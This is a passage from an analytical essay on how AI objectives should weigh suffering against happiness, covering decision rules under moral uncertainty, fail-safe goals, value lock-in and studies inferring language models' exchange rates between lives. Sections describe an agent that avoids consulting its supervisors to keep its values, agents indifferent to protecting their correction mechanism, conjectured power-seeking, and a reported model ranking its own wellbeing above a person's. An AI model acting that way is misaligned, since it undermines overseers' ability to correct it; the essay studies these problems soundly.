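The second and third definitions count lives regardless of how good or bad they are, so they can mislead a designer who uses V. If 51 people are mildly happy at 1 each and 49 are in torment at −100 each, the happy lives outnumber the unhappy ones, so this is not a net suffering outcome under either definition. But V is −4,849 when w is 1. A classical utilitarian should therefore be more willing to reject such a world than the head count implies.

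Sotala and Gloor don't think people with different values of w need to fight over extinction. They recommend looking for measures that reduce either the risk of extinction or the risk of astronomical suffering without increasing the other, because everyone could support them. In the example, protections that cut the large future's suffering from 1 to 0.01 without reducing its happiness would put it ahead of the small future at every w from 0 to 5,000. The empty future would then score highest only if w were above 100,000.

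### Human control or a rogue AI

A designer with a high w may doubt that keeping AI under human control would reduce suffering. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik expects that a rogue AI in control of Earth would colonise the galaxy to accomplish its goals, and would not necessarily respect human values such as preventing the suffering of weaker creatures. But he says that whether this would involve more suffering than other scenarios is a question "to explore further".

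Human values conflict here, since people who want to prevent suffering may also want the wildlife on other planets and the simulated minds that worry Moret. A rogue AI might have no interest in either, yet still create minds that are useful to it and that suffer.

Suppose the human-controlled future is the large one, with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a rogue AI would produce no happiness and either 0.1 or 10 units of suffering. If it would produce 0.1, the rogue future scores higher once w exceeds about 1,111. If it would produce 10, human control scores higher at every w. Even someone who gave happiness no weight should prefer human control here unless she was more than about 91% sure of the lower figure. These numbers are invented, but nobody has good evidence for better ones, and giving suffering more weight doesn't remove that uncertainty.

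### How much a small moral error could cost

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a future could seem wonderful and still fall far short of what was possible. They imagine a common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people are free, happy and at peace, and nature flourishes. Its inhabitants might still make serious errors without ever noticing. They might treat digital minds as property, or keep their civilisation small when a larger one would be far better. They might be wrong about whether bliss is all that matters, and for example fill the universe with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship matter too. They might also make the wrong trade-off between happiness and suffering, allowing some suffering to continue out of respect for autonomy when suffering ought to weigh extremely heavily.

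Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the future's value as a product of many such factors. If ten factors each reach 90% of their best level, the future achieves only about 35% of its possible value. If nine are perfect and one is at 10%, it achieves 10%. They conclude that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value.

An error in w fits this pattern if the right value is low. If w should be 1, an AI that picks the small future gets about half of the available value. But if w should be 2,000, an AI that uses 1 picks the large future, which is worth −1,000, instead of the small one, which is worth 300. This error doesn't fit the pattern, because factors between 0 and 1 can bring a product close to zero but never below it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse acknowledges that the essay series leaves out negative futures, though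 he doesn't consider them unimportant or very unlikely.

A commenter in the thread accepts that the best futures are a narrow target but doesn't think people should aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that humanity will probably miss, so the commenter would rather improve society step by step and settle for a very good future that is easier to reach. Moorhouse answers that he and MacAskill don't recommend doing whatever makes a great future most likely, such as concentrating power and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. He hopes that aiming high and improving gradually will usually call for similar actions.

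In the three-future example, an AI that aims for the best possible result at a w of 1 chooses the large future, while one that aims for a good result across a wide range of values chooses the small one. The commenter's objection is strongest for people who fear intense suffering, because missing the target could leave them with an outcome worse than nothing.

### When almost right is worse than random

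An AI with a random goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would probably destroy most of what people value, but it would have no reason to produce suffering for its own sake. An AI with nearly the right values would pay close attention to what minds feel, so a single error could lead it to produce suffering instead of happiness.

Suppose the example had a fourth option, a future with 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness. With w at 10, its score would be −10,000, so no sensible system would choose it. But if a programmer reversed the sign of V by mistake, the score would become 10,000, the highest of the four, and the AI would choose it. This single sign error would lead to a far worse result than a goal unrelated to feelings, and the better the AI is at optimizing, the worse the result would be.

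A misplaced zero point can do similar damage. If it makes bad lives count as slightly good, an AI maximising happiness might create them in enormous numbers. Testers might miss this error more easily than a reversed sign, because the AI would still prefer a better life to a worse one.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes a small case of a reversed sign. The researchers were training a language model to write text that human raters would score highly when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty for straying from ordinary language, and the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the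 problem only after it had finished.

The incident involved a small research model, and the researchers could fix the bug and start again. It is weak evidence of how often such errors happen in current systems. But it shows that a mistake can reverse a system's aim while leaving its competence intact, and that a detailed account of what is bad can then serve as a list of instructions. Gloor therefore asks for a path on which small mistakes don't lead to something much worse than if nobody had tried to build an excellent future. Fail-safe measures can serve that purpose, and so can leaving some things out, such as any need to create sentient minds. A system without that need has less opportunity to fill the world with suffering if someone gets a sign wrong.

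## Deciding when the right weights are uncertain

Suppose the designers of the national painkiller system have heard every argument about k and still can't settle on a value. They have 60% credence (degree of belief) in k = 1, which favours relieving 1,000,000 hours of mild pain at intensity 1, and 40% in k = 2, which favours relieving 1,000 hours of agony at intensity 100. They need a rule for acting under this uncertainty, and philosophers have proposed several that a machine could follow.

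- The system can act on the favoured view. It finds the k with the highest credence and behaves as if that k were certain.
- It can maximise expected moral value. It scores each option under each k, multiplies each score by the credence in that k, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.
- It can normalise the scores first, rescaling them so that they are equally spread out under every view, and then maximise expected value.
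- It can simulate a moral parliament, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote, and the system does what they decide.
- It can apply a veto, striking out every option that any serious view counts as terrible, and choose from what is left.

The same rules apply to doubts about r and w.

### Acting on the favoured view

If the system acts on whichever view it considers most likely, 60% credence in k = 1 leads it to relieve the mild pain. This rule never requires comparing scores across views, but it also ignores how much is at stake. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a choice between two options. The first is worth 5 under the slightly likelier view and 1 under its rival, while the second is worth 4 under both. The rule picks the first option, which seems to risk three points to gain one. Its defenders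 can reply that a point under one view may not be worth the same as a point under the other.

The rule's result also depends on how the designers divide up the views. Suppose they give 30% credence to k = 1 and 10% to each of seven values from 1.7 to 2.3. Relieving the agony is better under all seven, yet the system relieves the mild pain because k = 1 is the most likely single value. Gustafsson answers a similar objection by saying that the rule can count such versions of a view as one if they belong together. That is fair, but the designers then have to decide which versions belong together.

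Gustafsson helped develop the rule but now rejects it for a different reason. Suppose the designers are evenly split between k = 1 and k = 2 today, and tomorrow's news will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. The system will then choose between an option worth 5 under the view the news favours and 1 under the other, and an option worth 4 under both. The rule always selects the first option. If k = 1 is correct, there is a 60% chance that the news will favour it, so the rule's expected score today is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. The calculation for k = 2 is the same. Always choosing the second option would score 4, which is better under both views, and showing this doesn't require comparing value between them. The example assumes that the available options depend on the news, but Gustafsson also gives a more complex case without that assumption.

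Some machines rank moral theories in a fixed order instead of assigning them credences. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes one such planner and tests it on a dilemma about stealing insulin, where a utilitarian theory favours stealing and an absolutist one favours waiting. If the two theories have equal rank, the planner needs another rule to choose between them.

### Finding a common unit

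Maximising expected value takes account of how much is at stake under each view, but it needs a common unit. If an hour at intensity 1 counts as one unit under both views, the agony scores 100,000 when k is 1 and 10,000,000 when k is 2, while the mild pain scores 1,000,000 either way. Relieving the agony is 900,000 units worse than relieving the mild pain if k is 1, and 9,000,000 units better if k is 2. Relieving the agony therefore has the higher expected value if the credence in k = 2 exceeds 900,000 / 9,900,000, or about 9.1%.

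The designers could instead treat an hour at intensity 100 as equally bad under both views. They would then divide every score under k = 2 by 100, which does not change how that view ranks the options.

| Intensity at which an hour counts equally under both views | Advantage of relieving mild pain if k = 1 | Advantage of relieving agony if k = 2 | Credence in k = 2 needed to favour agony |
|---|---|---|---|
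| 1 | 900,000 | 9,000,000 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 900,000 | 90,000 | 90.9% |

With 40% credence in k = 2, the system relieves the agony if the views are scaled to agree about mild pain, and the mild pain if they are scaled to agree about agony. How to compare the views is therefore also a value choice, and in this case it matters more than whether the credence is 20% or 80%.

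In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) find the same problem when comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism. Prioritarians could be utilitarians with extra concern for people who are badly off, or utilitarians with less concern for people who are well off. Both descriptions fit everything prioritarians say about which acts are better. The designers also cannot simply assume that saving a life is worth the same under both theories, because the ratio between the two values depends on how long the life has already been. Suppose a utilitarian values a life at its length in years and a prioritarian values it at the square root of that length. Extending a life from 16 to 25 years is worth 9 to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian, a ratio of 9. Extending one from 64 to 73 years gives a ratio of about 17.

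The designers can at least ask what they are unsure about. Someone drawn to k = 2 may suspect that she has been underrating agony, which supports setting the views equal at intensity 1, or that she has been taking headaches too seriously, which supports setting them equal at intensity 100. In the two-envelope problem, people's knowledge of their own pain was a reason to prefer the human unit, but it doesn't help here because the designers already agree on how both pains feel.

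### Normalising the views

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options as equally good under every view and the worst as equally bad. With only two options, choosing to relieve the agony then requires 50% credence in k = 2, so this normalisation gives the same answer as following the favoured view.

Adding an option can change the result, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the system could also send out a contaminated batch that relieves nobody and causes 1,000 extra hours of agony. With k at 1, scores now run from −100,000 to 1,000,000, and the gap between relieving the mild pain and relieving the agony is 82% of that range. With k at 2, scores run from −10,000,000 to 10,000,000, and the gap is 45% of the range. Relieving the agony now requires 65% credence in k = 2, so a designer with 60% credence would switch to relieving the mild pain just because the contaminated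 batch had become an option.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. In this example, the required credence is then 63%, so the poison still matters. The designers could normalise over all possible decisions instead of only those available now, but they would need a way to weight each one.

The argument for normalising is that equally likely views should have equal influence. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that nobody can be unfair to a theory, so fairness is no reason to inflate the scores of a view on which little is at stake. They recommend equalising the variance only where there is no fact about how two views compare. Gustafsson argues that normalisation also fails his test, because it can lead to a plan that is worse under every view.

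### A moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) offered the parliament as a metaphor and said it was not yet fully specified. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour proportional chances voting, which gives an option with 40% of the votes a 40% chance of winning. Under simple majority rule, the 60 delegates for k = 1 would win every vote and have no reason to bargain.

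Suppose the parliament also has to decide whether to relieve 1,000 hours of agony or 9,000,000 hours of mild pain next year. The delegates for k = 1 care much more about next year's decision, because relieving the mild pain would then be 8,900,000 units better than relieving the agony, compared with 900,000 this year. The delegates for k = 2 care more about this year's decision, because relieving the agony would be 9,000,000 units better than relieving the mild pain, compared with 1,000,000 next year. The two groups can agree to relieve the agony this year and the mild pain next year.

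By their own scores, the delegates for k = 1 expect to gain 5,880,000 units from two lotteries and 8,900,000 from the deal. Those for k = 2 expect 4,000,000 from the lotteries and 9,000,000 from the deal. Everyone does better with the deal, and nobody has to compare units across views. If there is only one decision and it can't be divided, the delegates have nothing to trade.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, examines a version in which each view's representatives get a share of the resources and can then bargain. Without a bargain, 60% of the stock would relieve 600,000 hours of mild pain and 40% would relieve 400 hours of agony. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat the problem as pure bargaining without votes. They leave open whether this is better than maximising expected value with scores that depend on each view's structure.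 A parliament also allows the tactics used in real ones, including threats like those Cederborg identified in Bostrom's scheme for CEV.

### When a view with 1% credence decides everything

Now suppose the designers give 99% credence to k = 1 and 1% to a lexical threshold at intensity 50. If they represent the threshold by giving infinite value to relieving agony, the expected value of relieving it is also infinite, because 1% of infinity is infinity. The system will then relieve one hour of agony before any number of hours of mild pain, although its designers are almost certain that this is wrong.

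A very high k has nearly the same effect. If the system has 99% credence in k = 1 and 1% in k = 5, and uses an hour at intensity 1 as the common unit, it would allow about 100 billion hours of mild pain to prevent 1,000 hours of agony.

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a tiny chance of enough value always beats a certain, more modest gain. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) calls this extremely counterintuitive. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be overconfident for the designers to give the lexical view zero credence, since thoughtful people have held absolutist views and new arguments might support them. Accepting the infinite score doesn't work either. If the designers also give a small credence to a view on which ignoring a million people is infinitely wrong, both deliveries have a chance of infinite good and of infinite harm, so their expected values are undefined.

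The designers might limit how good or bad any outcome can be. But the value of relieving pain today could then depend on how much suffering there was in the distant past, and the system would behave strangely near the limit. They might also use the lexical view only to rank options, not to measure how much better one is than another. Its 1% would then count as 1% of a vote, but the system couldn't distinguish a case that matters enormously on that view from one that hardly matters.

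MacAskill and colleagues also suggest spreading credence over different common units. Mild pain could have the same weight under both views, which makes agony infinitely important by comparison. Or agony could have the same weight under both, which makes every unit under k = 1 as weighty as a unit of agony under the lexical view. Suppose the designers give this second version of k = 1 a credence of q. Relieving the mild pain then gains 900,000 × q top-priority units, and relieving the agony gains 1% of 100,000, or 1,000. The mild pain comes first once q exceeds about 0.11%. This gives the answer most people want, but in an odd way, because about 1.1% of the designers' credence determines the decision and the other 98.9% only breaks ties.

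Under the approach Makins proposes in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, the designer asks how much she would want each option if a given theory were true. She might find that her desire to relieve the agony would be strong but finite even if the lexical view were true. A finite desire prevents that view from overriding the others, but the approach also gives a view less influence if the designer happens not to care much about what it implies.

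Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that normalisation does not solve the problem of fanaticism and doubts that a solution borrowed from ordinary decision theory will work. Any solution may have drawbacks. Christian Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism in full generality conflicts with three plausible principles: that "better than" never runs in a circle, that (roughly) an option that does better whatever happens is not worse, and that for any outcome, there could be a better one and a worse one. A designer can still set an explicit limit on the influence of unlikely views. She will have to accept some awkward choices near the limit, but critics will be able to see where it is.

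Views that leave some options unranked can also cause problems. On Muñoz's view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. MacAskill and colleagues consider an agent who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 0.01% to such a view. She can save a hundred people or prevent one other person's headache. The unlikely view is compatible with any numbers for the two options, including a trillion for the headache, so a rule that recommends an option only if it comes out best on every possible set of numbers can't recommend saving the hundred. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by equalising the variance of each view's numbers, which scales the trillion down.

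### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

The rules so far assume that one of the views might be right and the designers don't know which. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI's objective should include uncertainty for a deeper reason. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of attractive principles. One proof, by Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows.

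1. Start with a million people whose welfare is 100. Raise them to 101 and add a vast number of people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. The result isn't worse, since everyone already there gains and the new lives are good.
2. Replace this population with an equally large one in which everyone is at 2. If enough people were at 1, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is better.
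4. It follows that the vast population at 3 is better than the original million at 100. But many people think that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

The four judgements form a cycle, so no score can be consistent with all of them. Eckersley argues that learning values from people doesn't avoid this, because people will make the same four judgements when asked to compare outcomes in pairs. Combining total and average welfare doesn't avoid it either, nor does using a voting rule to combine the rankings of different theories. Some philosophers reject one of the principles, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which to reject.

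He proposes letting the system be unsure. It could use a partial order, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. At least two of the four comparisons must then be uncertain, because any three definite ones would determine the fourth. Or it could attach a probability to each comparison. Any complete ranking gets at least one of the four wrong, so the four probabilities of error add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of six comparisons, at least one must be about 17% or more.

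The theorem allows a designer who is nearly sure that the fourth judgement is false to be nearly sure that the other three are true. So Eckersley's conclusion depends on his further claim that nobody is yet entitled to such confidence.

A system that finds no clear winner can wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option. Eckersley also suggests that the system take the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a required lead of 30 percentage points, the painkiller system would refer a 60–40 split to its supervisors, and the patients would remain in pain while the supervisors deliberated.

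He conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents that are uncertain of their objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. The conjecture about uncertain agents is doubtful for a system that maximises expected value, because averaging over k = 1 and k = 2 produces a single score, which the system can pursue as single-mindedly as any other. Uncertainty restrains a system only if its decision rule sometimes makes it hold back.

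### One person's doubts and many people's disagreement

A 60–40 split between moral views could describe one designer's doubts or a disagreement among a hundred people. Kevin Baum (not the Baum who wrote on social choice) and Slavkovik (2025) separate these cases in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Uncertainty aggregation combines moral perspectives weighted by their probability, while social aggregation combines different people's judgements. The paper also describes moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as privacy and welfare. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* notes that philosophers have studied uncertainty and disagreement in two very different research programmes.

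Suppose each of a hundred people has 60% credence in k = 1 and 40% in k = 2, and all use an hour at intensity 1 as the common unit. All hundred want the system to relieve the agony, because 40% is well above 9.1%. If instead sixty people are certain of k = 1 and forty are certain of k = 2, the average credences are the same, but sixty people want the system to relieve the mild pain. If the designers put the average credences into an expected-value formula, the system relieves the agony, against the wishes of a majority who are certain of their view.

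Baum and Slavkovik agree with the other Baum, who wrote on social choice, that designers still have to make moral choices when they collect people's judgements. They add that collecting judgements can hide those choices inside a trained model, and they ask for systems whose assumptions are explicit and open to challenge and revision.

### Avoiding the worst outcomes first

A veto appeals to designers who can't agree on weights, but it can rule out every option. Baum and Slavkovik describe a moderation system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it suppresses a historical record, but keeping it raises concerns about the child's dignity. If any serious objection counts as a veto, the system may have no permissible option. The painkiller system has the same problem if 1,000 hours of untreated agony are terrible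 on one view and 114 years of untreated mild pain are terrible on another. It then has to choose the least objectionable option, ask a person or wait.

Vetoes work better against rare outcomes that nearly every view condemns. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) builds on this idea by proposing that designers identify and avoid the futures they least want before trying to bring about the best one. Avoiding a set of terrible outcomes may be much easier than creating a utopia, which requires the right people to build the AI, describe good values, program them correctly and avoid many unforeseen errors.

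For example, a future with 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness has a negative score for every w above zero, so designers can guard against it without settling on a value of w. But guarding against that future doesn't help them choose between the large and small futures.

Gloor suggests several fail-safe measures. Researchers could compare ways of specifying values by how bad the result would be if each failed, and solve the problems behind the worst near misses first. They could also give a system a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. Early systems could be trained on harmless practice goals in case one becomes powerful unexpectedly. He admits the safety check is hard to design, because people with different values would have to agree on it and it would have to trigger at the right time.

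Gloor's own analysis points to a further danger of a modest backup goal. An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to devote few resources to anything else, but one designed only to protect a single paperclip has vast resources to spare for research and defence. The programs it runs for those purposes might suffer. A backup goal should therefore limit the resources the system uses as well as what it aims to achieve.

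Gloor thinks nearly all value systems would find fail-safe measures good or at worst unobjectionable. This is plausible when the measures sacrifice little, but less so when they mean giving up a great deal of happiness. He suggests that an AI devoted to happiness might give up, say, no more than 15% of the happiness and avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause, but he offers no evidence for the figure. He leaves open whether making an AI willing to accept correction would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering.

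### Keeping values open to revision

Designers who doubt their choice of k have a reason to let people change it later, but a system that already has values may have a reason to interfere with the change. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the example of an agent split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which value is right. If it judges its future actions by its present values, asking has an expected score of 1 and causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

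Judging each future action by the values the agent will have at the time removes that error but leaves another. Suppose the painkiller system is evenly split between k = 1 and k = 2, uses an hour at intensity 1 as the common unit, and predicts that its ethics board would say k = 1. If it asks the board, it will relieve the mild pain and score 1,000,000. If it doesn't ask, it can relieve the agony, with an expected score of 5,050,000, so it avoids asking. With an hour at intensity 100 as the common unit, not asking has an expected score of 505,000, which is less than the 1,000,000 from asking, so the same system asks. The choice of unit therefore determines whether the system consults its supervisors, as well as affecting how it weighs the two pains.

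Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which nothing the agent does may change the expected probability that a given set of values is correct. If the agent already knows that the board will say k = 1, it must already believe that k is 1, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition must also hold given any fact about the world. Otherwise the agent might avoid learning, for example, that the right option is the harder one. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, which may also be too strict to be useful.

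He does show how to make an agent indifferent to a change of values. When its supervisors replace its values u with new values v, its score becomes

v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u without the change)

Suppose the system expects 1,000,000 units if k stays at 1 and 10,000,000 if k becomes 2. If k changes, it then subtracts 10,000,000 and adds 1,000,000, so it expects 1,000,000 either way and has no reason to resist or encourage the change. But it also has no reason to prepare for it. A system that will switch to k = 2 tomorrow would still use its last shipment on headaches tonight. It might not protect the mechanism that lets people revise its values, and it might build other agents without one.

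Even a system that fully accepts revision can end up with worse values. Armstrong wants agents to resist illegitimate changes, which requires someone to say which changes are legitimate. People who fear value drift would rather fix good values while they can. Suppose there is a 2% chance each decade that someone permanently corrupts the system's values. Over five hundred years, the chance of corruption is about 64%. A system that is completely open to revision can therefore end up locked into values chosen by whoever seizes control of it.

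People who fear early lock-in answer that today's values are probably partly wrong, and that locking them in would make the errors permanent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the present k is badly wrong, and later revision would correct a bad k 70% of the time. Revision would also replace a good k with a bad one with probability c. The chance of ending up with a bad k is 9% plus 70% of c, so leaving k open to revision is better if c is below 30%. Nobody can measure c, but designers can lower it by requiring delays, broad agreement and a way to undo each change.

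Designers could leave k, r and w open to revision while making it very hard to repeal a ban on creating minds in torment, or to change who may revise the system. Yudkowsky's objection to a bill of rights applies here, since some of the protected rules may be mistaken. A short list of protected rules is safer than a long one, and designers should prefer rules that would do much less harm if wrongly enforced than if wrongly repealed.

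Openness also does little good if the system has already done something irreversible. The small future could later grow into the large one if people decided that w should be low, but the empty future could never change. This is a reason to delay drastic choices, though someone with a very high w will reply that delay lets future people choose the large future and the suffering in it.

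## Getting the weights into a trained model and testing them

Once designers have settled on a k and on who may change it, they still have to get it into the system. They could type the number into a machine that computes V, but a language model has no such setting, since none of the billions of parameters that training adjusts is k. The designers can write "use k = 2" in the instructions the model reads before each task, and a capable model will probably apply it in explicit calculations. But the same model may also draft triage advice and answer nurses' questions, and in those tasks it will rely on what it learned about pain in training.

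### How values get in during training

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Nobody sets a number for how bad agony is at this stage. Millions of writers unintentionally shape how the model weighs it, and the developer chooses whose writing to include. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains why larger models from different companies have similar preferences, since the companies use much of the same text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that the text comes from people with very different values, so a model may pick up several sets of values instead of one.

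Developers then use human ratings. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A standard formula links the scores to the picks:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer that sends the painkillers to the pharmacies. Under the formula, that answer scores 0.85 points higher. The gap depends on how many raters agreed, not how much they cared, so thirty raters who think it monstrous to leave people in agony have the same effect as thirty with a faint preference for the hospital. Because training rewards the higher score, the model will tend to choose the pharmacies nearly every time, not 70% of the time. The raters make the value choice, together with whoever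 recruited them and wrote their instructions. Again nobody states a number, and many raters are probably thinking about whether the answer is clear and polite.

A company can also write down principles and train the model to follow them, for instance by having a model judge answers against the text. The people who write the document then choose the values, and outsiders can read what they chose. Such a document could specify a k, but the ones the largest companies have published describe values in words and give no exchange rates.

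Further training on chosen examples is the route on which somebody can most easily state a number. Mazeika and colleagues tried it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. They wanted it to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly, but they simulated the assembly. For each question, a larger model played six American citizens, with ages, jobs and incomes from census data and a political party assigned at random. The researchers recorded the share p of the six who chose the first option, and trained the small model to reduce

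loss = −p × ln(P) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − P)

where P is the model's own probability of choosing that option. The loss is lowest when P equals p, so if four of the six citizens choose an option, training pushes the model towards choosing it two-thirds of the time. After training on 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%.

A designer could use the same method to teach a model a value of k. She would invent thousands of shipments, score them by V with k at 1.5, and train the model on the results. Critics could then dispute the number she chose. But the new questions in the experiment came from the same pool as the training questions, so the 90.6% is weak evidence of how the model would draft a health budget. The researchers did find less political bias in the model's preferences about American policies, which is some evidence that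 the change extended beyond those questions. A bigger weakness is that the simulated citizens' opinions came from another language model, so the values still came largely, if indirectly, from that model's training.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to specific rules, because people and models can apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for the most dangerous cases, such as never providing meaningful help with biological weapons (Fortune, 2026).

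A fixed k would be the kind of specific rule that Anthropic tries to avoid. In its constitution, Anthropic instead gives Claude a long list of considerations to weigh, in no particular order, including the interests of non-human beings who matter morally. Where moral theories disagree, Anthropic asks Claude to spread its confidence over several views rather than adopt one fixed framework. This resembles the methods for moral uncertainty, but Anthropic doesn't say which method to use, and the choice can change who gets the painkillers.

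Anthropic is most explicit about the welfare of Claude itself. It doesn't want to "overstate the likelihood of Claude's moral patienthood", meaning that Claude's interests count morally, or to dismiss the possibility. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* also quotes Anthropic's admission that some questions about AI sentience "may never be fully resolved". The company says it cares about Claude's wellbeing partly for Claude's own sake and partly because that wellbeing may affect Claude's judgement and safety. In terms of V, Anthropic declines to give a p for Claude but behaves as though p were above zero.

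OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI last revised it on 18 August 2026. The changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern how models should relate to teenagers, handle false premises and describe their own limits, and none is about suffering or animals. Editions from 2025 instructed the assistant to describe the significant views fairly when people disagree. They also instructed it to treat its own consciousness as an open question if a user pressed it, and neither claim nor deny having experiences.

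On AI welfare, Anthropic writes about what it might owe its model, while OpenAI's 2025 guidance was about what the model should tell users. Neither company gives a rate for weighing headaches against agony, or hens against people. That is reasonable for an assistant that only discusses the painkiller case, since it can set out both designers' views and let the user choose. But an agent that has to dispatch the shipment will pick one delivery itself, using judgement it acquired mostly from pretraining text and human ratings.

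### Exchange rates between lives

If nobody has stated the numbers, researchers can try to infer them from a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ran from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times, swapped the order of the options, and then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome x got an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit

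P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ, the standard normal curve, turns the result into a probability. A result of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

To find exchange rates, they asked about different quantities N of the same good, such as lives saved in one country, and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then looked for the quantities at which two goods had equal utility. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

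An exchange rate such as "ten for one" is less exact than it sounds. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. If two goods have different values of a, the exchange rate also changes with the quantity. For example, if the curve for one good is ln(N) and the curve for another is half of that, one unit of each is equally good, but ten units of the first equal a hundred of the second. The utilities also partly measure how reliably a model picks an outcome. A model might choose two lives over one 99% of the time, and a thousand lives over one 99% of the time, without valuing the two gains similarly. A designer who wants k should therefore use the quantities at which a model is indifferent, not the ratio of its fitted utilities.

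Forcing a choice may create some of these preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries from the original study. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose "No preference" for every pair. They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so their result doesn't correspond exactly to the ten-to-one figure. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that neutral answers are widespread. When 24 models were allowed to answer that two options were equal or that the answer depended on something, they did so for between 48.2% and 100% of direct questions.

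Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that a model with no clear preference often picks "A" every time, or "B" every time, whichever outcome the letter stands for. They treat this as indifference, and their utilities fit better when they average over both orders. This pattern may explain some of the order effects that Wasson and colleagues found.

Adding a neutral option doesn't show that the exchange rates are meaningless. A model trained to be tactful may answer "No preference" about nationalities whatever it would do with only one ambulance to send, and the painkiller system has to send its shipment somewhere. But a leaning that disappears when the model can decline to choose is weak evidence of what Mazeika and colleagues call "deeply ingrained biases". A better experiment would keep the neutral option and vary the numbers. A model that values all lives equally should be neutral between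 one Japanese life and one American life, and should save ten Americans over one Japanese person. If it is still neutral at ten to one, either the exchange rate is real or the model is ignoring the numbers.

Mazeika and colleagues checked how stable their results were by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, rewording the question and placing it inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it barely changed. Trhlik and colleagues instead varied the task the model was doing when it chose. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task, which produced 122,500 votes per model.

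The broad ranking of outcomes was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, for example. But the exchange rates between outcomes changed. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. Animal welfare, human life and the model's own preservation were the least stable subjects. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

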